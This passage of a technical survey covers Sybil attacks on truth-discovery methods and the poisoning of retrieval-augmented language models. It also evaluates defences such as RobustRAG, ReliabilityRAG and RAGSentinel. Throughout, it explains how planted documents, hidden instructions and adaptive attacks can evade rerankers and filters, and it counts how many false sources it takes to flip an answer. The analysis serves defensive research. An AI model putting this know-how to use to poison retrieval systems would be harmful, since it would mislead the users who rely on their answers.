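A Sybil attack is one party's use of many false identities. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network protects a file by keeping copies on several machines. Douceur points out that this works only if the machines are different. If one machine uses five identities, a user may store five copies on it and lose them all at once.

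A computer that knows others only through their messages can ask a trusted agency whether two of them are distinct, test them itself, or rely on those it has already accepted to vouch for others. Douceur proves that the last two methods have severe limits. Suppose the computer tests all newcomers at once with a puzzle that takes the full computing power of the weakest honest participant. An adversary with ten times that power can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the adversary can reuse the same machine for each one and create an unlimited number of false identities.

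Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs ten vouches, an adversary who gets ten identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. If honest participants don't coordinate their tests, even an adversary with one weak machine can present a different name to each group of ten, so 1,000 honest participants would end up vouching for 100 false identities.

Douceur concludes that a large network can't rule out the attack without a central authority, except under conditions that no real network meets. The authority may be easy to overlook. One storage system he discusses identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature that let machines vary their addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave. Domain names give an agent even less protection, because the registration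 system keeps each name unique but lets one person own any number of them.

### Copiers, false identities and honest agreement

A bookshop that copies another's listings may still correct a mistake it notices, so ACCUCOPY keeps part of its vote. The number of real bookshops is also limited. An adversary with false identities, however, chooses how many to create and what each one claims about every item. The adversary can also make them disagree on purpose, and copy detection would count that disagreement as evidence of independence.

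If five little-known sites each make the same single claim, the table of claims looks the same whether the sites are honest, copy one another or belong to one person. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs information from outside the table, such as each site's history or proof of who runs it.

### The price of Carey's employer

ACCU's formula gives the number of identities an adversary needs to change one answer. With five possible false values, S1's reliability of .97 gives UCI a ratio of 161.7. Suppose the adversary promotes an employer that no other source has named. Each identity with a reliability of .4 contributes a ratio of 3.3, and these ratios multiply. The adversary therefore needs five such identities to exceed UCI's ratio, since four reach only 123 and five reach 412. If the identities have earned a reliability of .8, each contributes 20, and two are enough because they reach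 400.

| Reliability of each false identity | Ratio | Needed against S1 | Against two sources like S1 | Against three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 1.25 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| .4 | 3.3 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| .8 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The number of false identities needed grows roughly in proportion to honest support and depends heavily on how much the method trusts an unknown source. At a reliability of one in six, the ratio is exactly 1, so no number of identities can change the answer. An operator could start every unknown website at that level, but then honest new websites would have no influence either.

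The number of identities needed to beat S1 also depends on the assumed number of false values. If that number is 100, as Dong and colleagues assumed for their bookshop data, two identities with a reliability of .4 are enough.

The table understates the danger because it keeps the reliabilities fixed. With four identities at .4, the false employer loses the first round to UCI, with a probability of 41% against 54%. But that narrow result lowers S1's estimated reliability to about .90 and its ratio to about 46, so the false employer leads the second round by about 73% to 21%. The same feedback led ACCU to overrate S3 and S4.

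A reliability of .8 is also easy to reach, since it takes only four accepted truths and one rejected lie. To outweigh S1, the adversary needs two websites that each publish one lie and four true facts copied from any good reference work.

### More and more coordinated identities

In *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as the number of coordinated identities grows. The four independent researchers built KNDB, a PostgreSQL database extension that decides which of two conflicting entries to keep, and compared it with TruthFinder, CRH, ACCU and CATD. CATD allows for the greater uncertainty about sources with few claims.

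The first data set contained 33,971 claims from 895 online bookstores about who wrote which books, with known answers for 100 books. The researchers added up to ten false identities per book that all named the same wrong author. The table gives the share of the 100 books that each method got right.

| Method | 1 identity | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNDB | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| CRH | 58% | 59% | 59% | 23% |
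| CATD | 55% | 55% | 42% | 10% |
| ACCU | 53% | 53% | 29% | 6% |
| TruthFinder | 53% | 47% | 12% | 1% |

The other data set came from 85 paid workers who labelled 1,000 short texts as positive or negative, with about 20 labels per text. Here the added identities always gave the wrong label.

| Method | 1 identity | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNDB | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
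| CRH | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0% |
| CATD | 95.5% | 95.3% | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ACCU | 96.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TruthFinder | 90.5% | 69.0% | 55.7% | 49.4% | 48.2% |

ACCU improved as the number of liars rose to five. With only two possible labels, a source that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right. Once ACCU gives such a source a reliability below one half, the source's vote for "positive" counts as evidence for "negative". At ten identities, ACCU treated the liars as reliable and counted the honest workers' votes as evidence against the correct labels.

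A second test on the bookstore data shows that the damage came from coordination among the false identities. When each added identity gave a different wrong author, the four truth-discovery methods scored the same with ten identities as with one. ACCU stayed at 53%, compared with 6% when all ten gave the same wrong author. This supports the earlier objection to RA-RAG's test, in which the bad sources chose their errors independently.

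The study used the basic version of ACCU, without copy detection, and Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that copy-detecting versions may shift the point of collapse. The shift could be large, because identities that share false values on many books leave the kind of evidence that copy detection relies on. In Dong and colleagues' simulation, even hundreds of exact copies failed. The results therefore apply best to an adversary who has hidden the connection between the identities, or to an agent that doesn't check for one.

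### Where the collapse comes from

Maguluri and colleagues argue that the point of collapse is predictable. Each method adds up the weights of the sources behind each value and picks the largest total. Adding identities raises the false value's total, while the honest total stays where it is. If honest and false sources have similar weights, the false value wins when

number of false identities ≈ ρ × honest support

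where ρ is a constant for each method. They estimate it at about 1 for TruthFinder, CATD and ACCU, and slightly more for CRH, whose weighting leaves a small margin against a lone liar.

Honest support here counts only the sources that give the true value in its most common accepted form. Two bookstores that list "O'Leary, Timothy J." and "Timothy J O'Leary" agree, but a method that compares exact text counts them as supporting different values. Merging the two spellings raises the number of identities an adversary needs, so recognising equivalent values (premise 5) is part of the defence against false identities.

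The researchers' prediction for the bookstore data matched the results reasonably well for a simple rule. The median honest support was 4, and they predicted a collapse at three to five identities. ACCU, CATD and TruthFinder had all dropped sharply by five, while CRH did not drop sharply until somewhere between five and ten.

The rule does less well on the labelled texts. Median honest support was 14, and the researchers predicted a collapse at between 14 and 20 identities. They report that it came at 20, but their table shows CATD and ACCU at zero by ten. This is probably because the rule leaves out honest mistakes. There were only two labels, so if 14 of 20 workers chose the right one, the other six chose the attacker's. Eight false identities would then tie the vote at 14 each. Honest support alone can therefore overstate the protection, especially for yes-or-no questions or false beliefs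 that many people already hold.

The researchers also replaced each method's weights with plain voting. With one to five identities, CRH, CATD and ACCU beat voting by 4 to 26 percentage points. With ten, CATD and ACCU scored zero, 29 points below voting, so voting must still have been right on about 29% of the texts, presumably those with the strongest honest support. Voting judges each text separately, but CATD and ACCU got these texts wrong too because they carried over the trust that the liars had gained on other texts.

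An agent rarely knows whether it is above or below the threshold. Estimating reliability helps when honest sources are ahead, but when they are behind, it can get questions wrong that a simple count would get right. For an obscure item with one or two honest pages, the threshold may be one or two false identities.

### Ranking writers by their earlier records

KNDB's accuracy stays flat because it doesn't count sources. It labels every entry as measured, derived or inferred, ranked from highest to lowest, and one entry of higher rank outweighs any number of lower rank. The writer of an entry can't choose its label, because the database assigns it from records that existed before the dispute.

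In practice, the labels mostly describe a writer's history. The top rank for bookstores went to sellers that had many listings and usually wrote authors' names in "Last, First" form. The top rank for workers went to those who had scored best on a separate 20-question qualification test. A new identity has neither record, so it starts at a lower rank however many others are created with it.

This idea is sound, but it has drawbacks. KNDB is only as accurate as its top-ranked sources, and it was wrong on 37 of the 100 books. On the labelled texts it did slightly worse than CRH until the collapse. It also resolves exact ties in favour of the earlier entry, so it scored zero on three tests of changing facts, where the later entry was right. An agent that tracks changing facts, such as where people work, would need a different rule.

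The study's most prominent figures, gains of 63 and 92.7 points, provide little evidence about any of this. They compare KNDB with a database that accepts whichever entry has the highest stated confidence. In the attack tested, false entries always have higher stated confidence than honest ones, so this database scored zero by design.

### Earning a record in order to abuse it

Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows the ranking rule can first reach the top rank by answering the qualification questions correctly or publishing enough ordinary book listings. They say KNDB's order of ranks, which they call the lattice, then provides no defense.

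The ranking rule may make this attack easier. Within a rank, KNDB prefers the more specific entry and then the one with the higher stated confidence. Specificity was the same throughout these tests, and writers state their own confidence, so a single top-ranked identity that states full confidence would beat any number of honest top-ranked sources that state less. The adversary would therefore need only one identity with a good record, which for the labelling task means doing well on 20 questions, whereas under ACCU it would need more identities for each honest source it had to outweigh.

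This kind of deception requires little inside knowledge. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes workers who know only their own tasks and answer some of them correctly to appear honest.

Crowdsourcing companies often respond with golden tasks, which are questions with known answers mixed in with the real work. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that groups suspicious workers and deals with the shortage of golden tasks, and reports that it is highly accurate against coordinated workers. Golden tasks work best when workers can't tell them from real ones. But a website's author chooses which facts to publish, and can stick to facts that anyone could check before publishing a lie.

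Earning a good record takes time, and an operator can lengthen the wait by requiring years of accurate publication. The operator can also withdraw a source's rank once someone exposes a lie, but the agent may already have acted on it. Some adversaries can skip the wait by taking over a page that already has a good record.

### Grouping accounts that belong together

The remaining defences try to limit the identities themselves. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and about eleven approaches without finding a general solution. The most common proposal was resource testing, which Douceur had shown to be inadequate in practice.

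An operator who can't stop people from opening several accounts may still be able to tell which accounts belong to the same person. *A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which phone users report the strength of Wi-Fi signals at four places. To make three of the signals look strong, one user reports −50 from three accounts (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal).

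| Place | CRH's estimate without the attacker | With the attacker's three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −84.23 | −56.06 |
| 2 | −82.01 | −86.17 |
| 3 | −75.22 | −53.29 |
| 4 | −72.72 | −55.35 |

The attacker reported nothing about the second place, but CRH's estimate for it still changed because the false reports elsewhere had altered the honest users' weights. An attack on one item could similarly spoil an agent's answers about others.

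Lin and colleagues' defence groups accounts that seem to share a phone, complete nearly the same tasks or follow the same route. It identifies a phone by tiny manufacturing flaws in its motion sensors. Each group counts as one source, and a larger group starts with less weight. At the first place, the three accounts would start with a combined weight of 0.4, against 0.8 for each honest user. The defence keeps the reports from grouped accounts because some groups will be mistakes, such as two friends walking together.

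This assumes the attacker can't tamper with the phone or forge the time of a report. Web pages offer weaker clues. An agent might group sites by registration date, hosting company or shared advertising accounts, but an adversary who expects this can vary them all for a little extra money.

### Vouching and verified accounts

Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos to decide which ones should be recommended, combines e-mail verification with vouching between users. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's software, which gives full trust to users with an e-mail address from an organisation that controls who gets one, such as the World Health Organization, rather than from a free e-mail provider. Verified users can vouch for others, who can then vouch for more people.

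The software limits how much trust vouching can create. If a user vouches for m people, each vouch passes on 1/(5 + m) of the user's trust, reduced by a fifth. Nobody's trust can exceed 1. If a fully trusted user turned hostile and vouched for 100 false accounts that all vouched for one another, those accounts would together receive about 3.2 units of trust. Hoang and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed four times the user's own trust, however many accounts the user creates. The simple vouching that Douceur analysed had no such limit.

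The proof bounds the damage each hostile user can do, so the system still needs most trusted users to be honest and careful about whom they vouch for. It also needs users who know one another. Links between websites form a graph too, but a link doesn't mean its author has checked who runs the other site.

Tournesol gives untrusted accounts some influence to avoid excluding newcomers. For each video, their combined extra voting weight can't exceed 2 units plus a tenth of the trusted weight. In a simple weighted vote, which is less robust than Tournesol's actual method, untrusted accounts could therefore outvote two fully trusted users, by 2.2 to 2, but not three. The cap works well for popular videos and poorly for those that almost nobody has rated, so an adversary would again do best by targeting an obscure video.

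### Paying for honest reports

Another approach is to make lying unprofitable. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of a website that pays customers to report whether a plumber did good work. It pays only if a report matches another customer's, at $1.54 for a good report and $2.62 for a bad one. A customer who got good work thinks there is an 87% chance the next customer will too, so an honest report earns $1.34 on average and a false one $0.34. After bad work, an honest report earns $1.60 on average and a false one $0.60.

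These payments work if the other customers are honest. But if everyone agrees to report good work every time, the reports always match and everyone gets paid. Jurca and Faltings instead compare each report with at least four others and pay more when all but one of them match, so a group whose reports always match earns less than an honest one. No payment rule can help if one person controls every identity, but these payments can deter smaller groups of colluders. In Jurca and Faltings's simulations, the cost rises exponentially once more than a third of the participants collude.

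Some of their rules handle a person with several false identities by making it most profitable for the group's reports to reflect what its members observed. But all the rules assume participants want the payment. As Lin and colleagues point out, payment rules can discourage people who open extra accounts to collect more rewards, but not those who want to change the result. In the plumber example, an honest report earns only a dollar more than a false one, so a plumber could buy a false report for slightly more than a dollar. Search agents also don't usually pay the websites they read, so they have no payment to withhold.

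### The cost to honest sources

Verification by a trusted authority is the most direct answer to Douceur's argument, and it suits a company's internal documents or a database with registered contributors. Knowing who made each claim makes it harder for one source to be counted twice. However, a verified source can still make false claims, and the method works only if the authority can't be fooled or bribed.

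On the open web, any such limit also excludes some honest sources. The threshold in the KNDB study depends on honest support as well as the number of false identities, so a rule that removes eight false sites and eight honest ones may leave an item no safer than before. The loss is greatest for items that only a few people know about. If S1 were Carey's own unverified homepage, an agent that accepted only verified sources would have no source for UCI, even if nobody had planted false information.

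## Guarantees when only a few retrieved documents are poisoned

Limits on identities exclude some honest sources and still let some planted pages through. Another approach is to assume that a few planted documents will reach the model and try to prove that they can't change the answer. This proof, called a certificate, covers any text an adversary might write, as long as the number of poisoned documents stays within a stated limit.

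A system can be robust to a few poisoned documents without being accurate when honest sources disagree. For example, poisoned documents could not change the answers of a system that answered "Paris" to every question, but those answers would almost always be wrong. A system can also handle ordinary conflicts well and still be vulnerable to poisoning, as is the case with Astute RAG, which has a model reconcile its memory with retrieved text. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that Astute RAG, using Llama 3.2 3B, answered 66% of 100 news questions correctly with ordinary search results, but only 31% when the last of the ten documents was false.

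### A certificate from counting votes

The simplest certificate comes from having the model answer the question from each document separately and taking the most common answer. Suppose nine documents give seven votes to one answer and two to another. The most an adversary can do by replacing one document is to take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Replacing two documents leaves the vote at five to four, so the winner stands. Replacing a third would reverse the result. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up b, replacing r documents cannot change the winner as long as

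r < (a − b)/2

The rule counts replacements because the list of results has a fixed length, so every planted document that enters it pushes another one out.

The rule also works in reverse, which matters because an agent sees the votes only after any poisoning has happened. If the vote is seven to two and at most two of the nine documents are planted, restoring the originals could not change the winner. The agent can therefore compute the certificate from the votes without knowing which documents are bad. The certificate guarantees only that the original documents would have given the same answer, which may still be wrong, for example if the seven votes come from honest staff pages that are out of date.

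The proof requires each document to affect only one vote. If the model reads all nine together, a planted document may change how it interprets the other eight.

The same count works for weighted sources, such as those in RA-RAG, provided the weights are fixed beforehand. The winning answer is then safe if its lead is more than twice the combined weight of the sources the adversary controls. Truth discovery often violates the fixed-weight condition, because planted claims can also lower the weights of honest sources.

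Many retrieved documents also contribute no useful vote. Shen and colleagues found that the true answer appeared word for word in only 31% of the documents retrieved for Natural Questions, 26% for the news questions and 19% for TriviaQA, though some other documents may have given it in different words. If three of ten documents support the true answer and the other seven contain nothing relevant, the true answer leads by three votes, and the certificate covers only one planted document. Two planted documents could win by two votes to one if they displaced two of the three that support the true answer.

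### RobustRAG

RobustRAG (Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models. It has two main versions. One gets a separate answer from each document, keeps the keywords that enough of the answers share, and writes the final answer from those. The other averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word when it reads each document alone. Both limit the influence of any single document. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that RobustRAG's proofs hold even if the attacker fully understands the defence, as long as the number of planted documents stays within the bound.

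RobustRAG assumes that enough unpoisoned documents can each answer the question on their own. This is a poor assumption for HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from two pages. A planted page can state a complete false answer even when no unpoisoned page contains the full correct one. In Quan and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 73% to 57% when there was no attack. With one planted document among ten, the attack still succeeded on 30% of the questions. On MS-MARCO, accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of the questions.

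Reducing documents to keywords also discards information that longer answers need. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write short biographies, the average quality score fell from 81 out of 100 with ordinary RAG to 61 with RobustRAG.

### ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG keeps documents whole and selects which ones the model should read. The model first answers from each document separately, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know". A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The results form a graph, with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers conflict. The system finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them and gives only that set to the model for the final answer.

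If several sets are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. In one of the paper's examples, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one such set and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another, so the system picks the first set.

Suppose that the contradiction checker is perfect, p of k documents are planted, all the honest documents agree, and every planted answer contradicts every honest one. The honest documents then form a consistent set of size k − p. Any consistent set that contains a planted document can't include an honest one, so its size is at most p. If p is less than half of k, the honest set is the largest, and the system selects exactly those documents.

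Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the probability of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 15 documents, three of them planted, one version of the conditions requires the checker to report false contradictions for fewer than about 2% of pairs of honest documents and to miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions.

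The researchers also simulated smaller sets with higher error rates. Planted documents almost never got through until they made up about three of ten documents or seven of twenty. These limits apply only to relevant documents. If three honest documents state the answer, one planted document makes up a quarter of the relevant documents, which is more than the theorem for imperfect checkers allows.

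The proof and the simulations assume that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. An adversary can make them dependent, since one carefully worded answer may avoid contradicting any of the honest documents. Some false claims also don't contradict true ones. A page that praises an invented fitness tracker is compatible with a page that praises a real one, so both could end up in the selected set.

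The method also counts every document as independent evidence. In the table of five researchers, the largest consistent set on Carey's employer is S3, S4 and S5, so ReliabilityRAG would choose BEA.

In the main tests, ReliabilityRAG cost very little accuracy. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, when at most one document made a false claim:

| Method | News: no attack | News: false document first | News: false document tenth | Natural Questions: no attack | Natural Questions: false document first | Natural Questions: false document tenth |
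|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG lowered the score by 6.2 points when there was no attack, while the loss it could prevent under attack was at most 8 points. ReliabilityRAG lowered the score by less than one point without an attack. It also scored 80 on the biographies. With Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

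Shen and colleagues also tested heavier attacks on a version of the news questions in which every honest document contained the answer. When hidden instructions replaced the four lowest-ranked of ten documents, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy with Mistral 7B was about 52%, against 26% for RobustRAG. Even the better result shows considerable damage, since six honest documents remained.

### Sampling by rank

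Checking every possible set is practical for about 20 documents but not for 50. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two documents each, with each document 90% as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. The model answers from each sample, and the system looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers.

The top document has about a 10% chance of being selected on each draw, so a sample of two documents excludes it about 81% of the time. Shen and colleagues calculate that if an adversary holds a tenth of the total weight, there is at least a 97.86% chance that most of the 20 samples will be clean.

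The measured protection was much weaker than this figure suggests. In a test with hidden instructions, a planted document ranked first reached the final selection on 61.4% of the news questions, compared with 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. The gap at the top probably arises because irrelevant documents drop out, leaving the planted one with a larger share of the remaining weight. Ranking helps against planted pages near the bottom of the list, but it gives extra influence to one that reaches the top.

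### RAGSentinel

RAGSentinel, published in August 2026, doesn't compare answers. It uses a separate language encoder to measure how each document changes the encoder's internal state:

1. Record the state for the question alone and for the question with each document, then take the difference, called the shift.
2. Keep the dimensions that respond most and shorten unusually large shifts.
3. Subtract the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share.
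4. Find the geometric median of the remaining shifts.
5. Score each document by its distance from that median and from its nearest neighbours, then keep those with the lowest scores, up to half of the total.

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For numbers on a line, it is the ordinary median. One extreme value has little effect on it. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a median of 3. Changing 100 to 1,000 raises the mean to 202 but leaves the median at 3.

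Quan and colleagues prove that the selected documents are all honest if planted documents are a minority, honest shifts lie close together, and planted shifts lie far enough from them. The proof bounds how far p planted documents can pull the median away from the centre of the honest ones:

distance ≤ (largest distance between two honest documents) × k/(k − 2p)

The multiplier grows quickly as planted documents approach half of the total. The measured results, averaged over three question sets with ten documents each, also worsen.

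| Planted documents out of ten | Multiplier in the bound | Correct answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 5 | 44% | 36% |

When four of the ten retrieved documents are planted, the attack succeeds on more than a third of the questions. A majority of unpoisoned documents is therefore not enough to protect this method.

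The other conditions are hard to meet even with one planted document. Because step 3 subtracts the average, the shifts add up to zero, and the centre of the nine honest documents lies only a ninth as far from zero as the planted one. The theorem requires the honest centre's distance from zero to exceed the bound above, so no two honest documents can be further apart than about an eleventh of the planted document's distance from zero. Ordinary search results are unlikely to be that similar. In one of the paper's examples, about retirement accounts, two honest documents scored as more suspicious than one of the two planted ones. The theorem's conditions did not hold there, although the filter still removed both planted documents.

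An agent can't check these conditions while answering a question, because it would need to know which documents are poisoned. A vote avoids this problem because the agent can see the margin.

The filter works better in practice than its theorem would lead us to expect. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of attacks that planted one document among ten from 38% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 51% to 6% on HotpotQA. When there was no attack, the filter lowered Llama's accuracy from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, while Mistral 7B lost between 0 and 5 points on the three datasets. Much of this loss probably occurs because the filter discards at least half of the documents on every question.

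### When planted documents fill the results

All these guarantees assume a limit on how many of the retrieved documents are planted (premise 4). The PoisonedRAG experiment showed that the poisoned share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to this number, because attackers write their documents to match particular questions.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, overlook this difference in the theorem for their filter, RAGuard. They multiply the poisoned share of the database by the chance that a planted text passes the filter, and treat the result, x, as the chance that a retrieved document is poisoned and gets through. That would be reasonable if the retriever picked documents at random. The theorem then says that accuracy is at least

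1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓(½ − x)²x

Even if its assumptions hold, this bound never guarantees an accuracy above about 3% with five documents, because c is at most 1/162. The guaranteed accuracy also shrinks towards zero as poisoned documents become rarer, whereas a useful bound would increase.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate document and reorders the list. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that reranking stops many older attacks. They trained a reranker only on honest documents and used it to choose five documents from 100 candidates. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of an attack that plants a single document from 85.8% to 3.0%.

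Yang and colleagues then designed attacks with the reranker in mind. They again planted five documents per question.

| Attack | Planted share of the final five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 24% | 34.8% |
| New attack without access to the reranker | 56% | 63.0% |
| New attack with access to the reranker | 84% | 72.2% |

In the last row, planted documents make up about four of the five retrieved documents on average, so the methods above guarantee nothing. RobustRAG lowered the attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2% and made the system more than seven times slower. These results don't contradict RobustRAG's proof, which assumes fewer planted documents.

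The finding also weakens the case for treating rank as a sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have been refined for more than two decades to resist manipulation. That is a fair point about Google's top result, but the ranks in their experiments came from a reranker that scored how well a text matched the question. A company that searches its own documents may have no other ranking to use, and this kind of reranker can place a false text as high as a true one if both are relevant.

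### One planted document

Attacks can also succeed when planted documents are a small minority. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a single planted passage of at most 100 words in a system that retrieved five documents. The passage mentions the correct answer but presents it as a mistake. This undermines defences that treat a conflict with the model's memory as a warning sign, because the passage offers an explanation for the conflict.

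The researchers used only questions that the system had answered correctly without an attack. These are the success rates on HotpotQA:

| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 64% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 55% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 28% | 10% |

The results support reading documents separately. Across three question sets and six models, attacks succeeded 3% to 42% of the time against RobustRAG and 24% to 73% of the time against TrustRAG, a filter without a certificate. The highest rates against RobustRAG were again on HotpotQA, where a single unpoisoned page often isn't enough to answer the question.

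Newer models were not consistently safer. With GPT-5.5, the same attack succeeded on 44% of the HotpotQA questions, but an older attack that presents the false answer as an update succeeded on 91%. These figures may be too high because the researchers scored responses by text matching.

### Filters that look for signs of poisoning

TrustRAG, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups documents by the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent their meaning. It removes clusters of near-duplicates that seem to come from an attack, then has the model compare the remaining documents with its own knowledge. The clustering step works against an attacker who plants several versions of one text, but not against one who plants a single document, because that document has no near-duplicates.

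Quan and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that mixing different kinds of planted text also defeats the clustering. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, 11% to 17% of mixed attacks succeeded against TrustRAG, compared with 7% to 18% of attacks of a single kind.

RAGuard looks for unusual language and for texts that match the question suspiciously well. It splits each document into two parts and measures the perplexity of each, a language model's estimate of how surprising a text is. A document fails if either part's perplexity is unusually high or if the two values differ too much. The system also retrieves more documents than it needs so that enough remain after it discards some.

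Combining these checks gives less protection than RAGuard's theorem assumes. If three filters each miss 30% of planted texts and their errors are independent, only 2.7% pass all three. But a fluent text is likely to pass both perplexity checks, so the true figure could be as high as 30%. Yang and colleagues found that their planted texts had higher whole-document perplexity on average than honest ones, but the ranges overlapped too much for a simple threshold to separate them. RAGuard's comparison of two parts of a text may work better, though there is little for it to detect if an attacker writes evenly fluent text.

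*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the corpus twice. After the first search, it removes documents that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question, then gets a candidate answer from each of the rest. It rewrites the question around each candidate and searches again, leaving out the documents that produced the candidates. The model weighs the new evidence alongside its own knowledge.

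The second search offers another chance to find support for a true answer that was outnumbered in the first. But it works poorly for an item with only one honest page, because it excludes that page if the page supplied a candidate answer. For example, if S1 were the only page to name UCI as Carey's employer, ShieldRAG could consider UCI and then find no document to support it.

### Tests against an adversary who knows the defence

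A vote certificate holds whatever the planted documents contain, so an informed adversary can defeat it only by planting more documents or by targeting a question where few unpoisoned documents support the correct answer. A filter has to recognise planted documents, so a strong test of it must let the adversary change how those documents look.

Shen and colleagues tested one such change against ReliabilityRAG. Its contradiction checker rarely flags a conflict between "A or B" and "A", so they made the planted document push the model towards answering "A or B". When that document ranked first among 50, it reached the final selection on 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% under the ordinary attack. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 57.8% compared with 55.2%. The model often answered "A" because that answer appeared in the unpoisoned documents.

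This is encouraging, but the test covers only one idea, one small model and 100 questions, and it uses hidden instructions rather than false evidence. It also measures whether the final answer is correct, while someone promoting a product may be satisfied if the answer just mentions the product. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with deeper knowledge might find strategies they did not test.

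Quan and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on RAGSentinel, each aimed at a different part of the filter. For each question, the attacker generated 50 false documents and planted the one most likely to evade that part. These attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack. The attacker simulated the filter with BGE-M3, the encoder RAGSentinel uses by default, which makes the test stronger than if the attacker had used a different encoder.

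Choosing the best of 50 documents is still a much weaker attack than repeatedly rewriting one until it passes, so the test provides little support for the paper's claim that a false statement leaves a trace in the encoder that no rewriting can remove. Quan and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker who can query the defender's encoder. BGE-M3 is free to download, so an operator who uses it should assume that attackers can query it.

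Cheng and colleagues also designed two attacks to evade RAGuard and report that it remained effective. TrustRAG did poorly in outside tests even without an adaptive attacker. Zhurekbay and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Yang and colleagues designed their attack for the reranker, but it still succeeded on 48% of questions against TrustRAG. An attacker who had studied the filter could presumably do at least as well.

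Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG with up to five planted documents per question, each produced by one of three existing attacks chosen at random. This shows whether the defence can handle a mix of attacks, but all three were designed for systems that search only once. An adversary who knew about ShieldRAG's second search could plant pages for it too.

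## Knowledge graphs: extracting, merging and attacking facts

The defences above weigh whole documents or the answers drawn from them. An agent can instead break documents into single facts in advance and store them in a knowledge graph, a network of entities (such as people, places and products) joined by relations. Truth discovery needs a table of claims, and a knowledge graph is close to one. But a program has to build the graph from prose, so the graph's value depends on premise 5, that claims are extracted and matched correctly.

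### From text to graph

GraphRAG, a system from Microsoft, builds its graph in four steps:

1. It cuts the documents into short chunks.
2. A language model lists the entities in each chunk and the relations between them. "Carey teaches at UCI" becomes the triple (Carey, employer, UCI), made up of a subject, a relation and an object.
3. The system merges mentions that seem to refer to the same entity, so that "Michael Carey", "Prof. Carey" and "he" all lead to one point in the graph.
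4. It groups closely connected entities into clusters, and a language model writes a summary of each cluster.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system answers a specific question. The system finds the entities whose descriptions most resemble the question, collects their relations along with related chunks and cluster summaries, and gives everything to a language model. Relations between two selected entities rank first, and a relation also ranks higher if its entities are well connected. An agent asked which city Carey's employer is in can go from Carey to UCI to Irvine, even if no single page mentions both facts. For broad questions about the whole corpus, the system relies on the cluster summaries.

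Triples suit truth discovery because they make claims comparable. The subject and relation identify the item, the object is the value, and the page is the source. Twenty pages that describe Carey's job in different words can become entries in one row of a table.

### When the program makes the mistake

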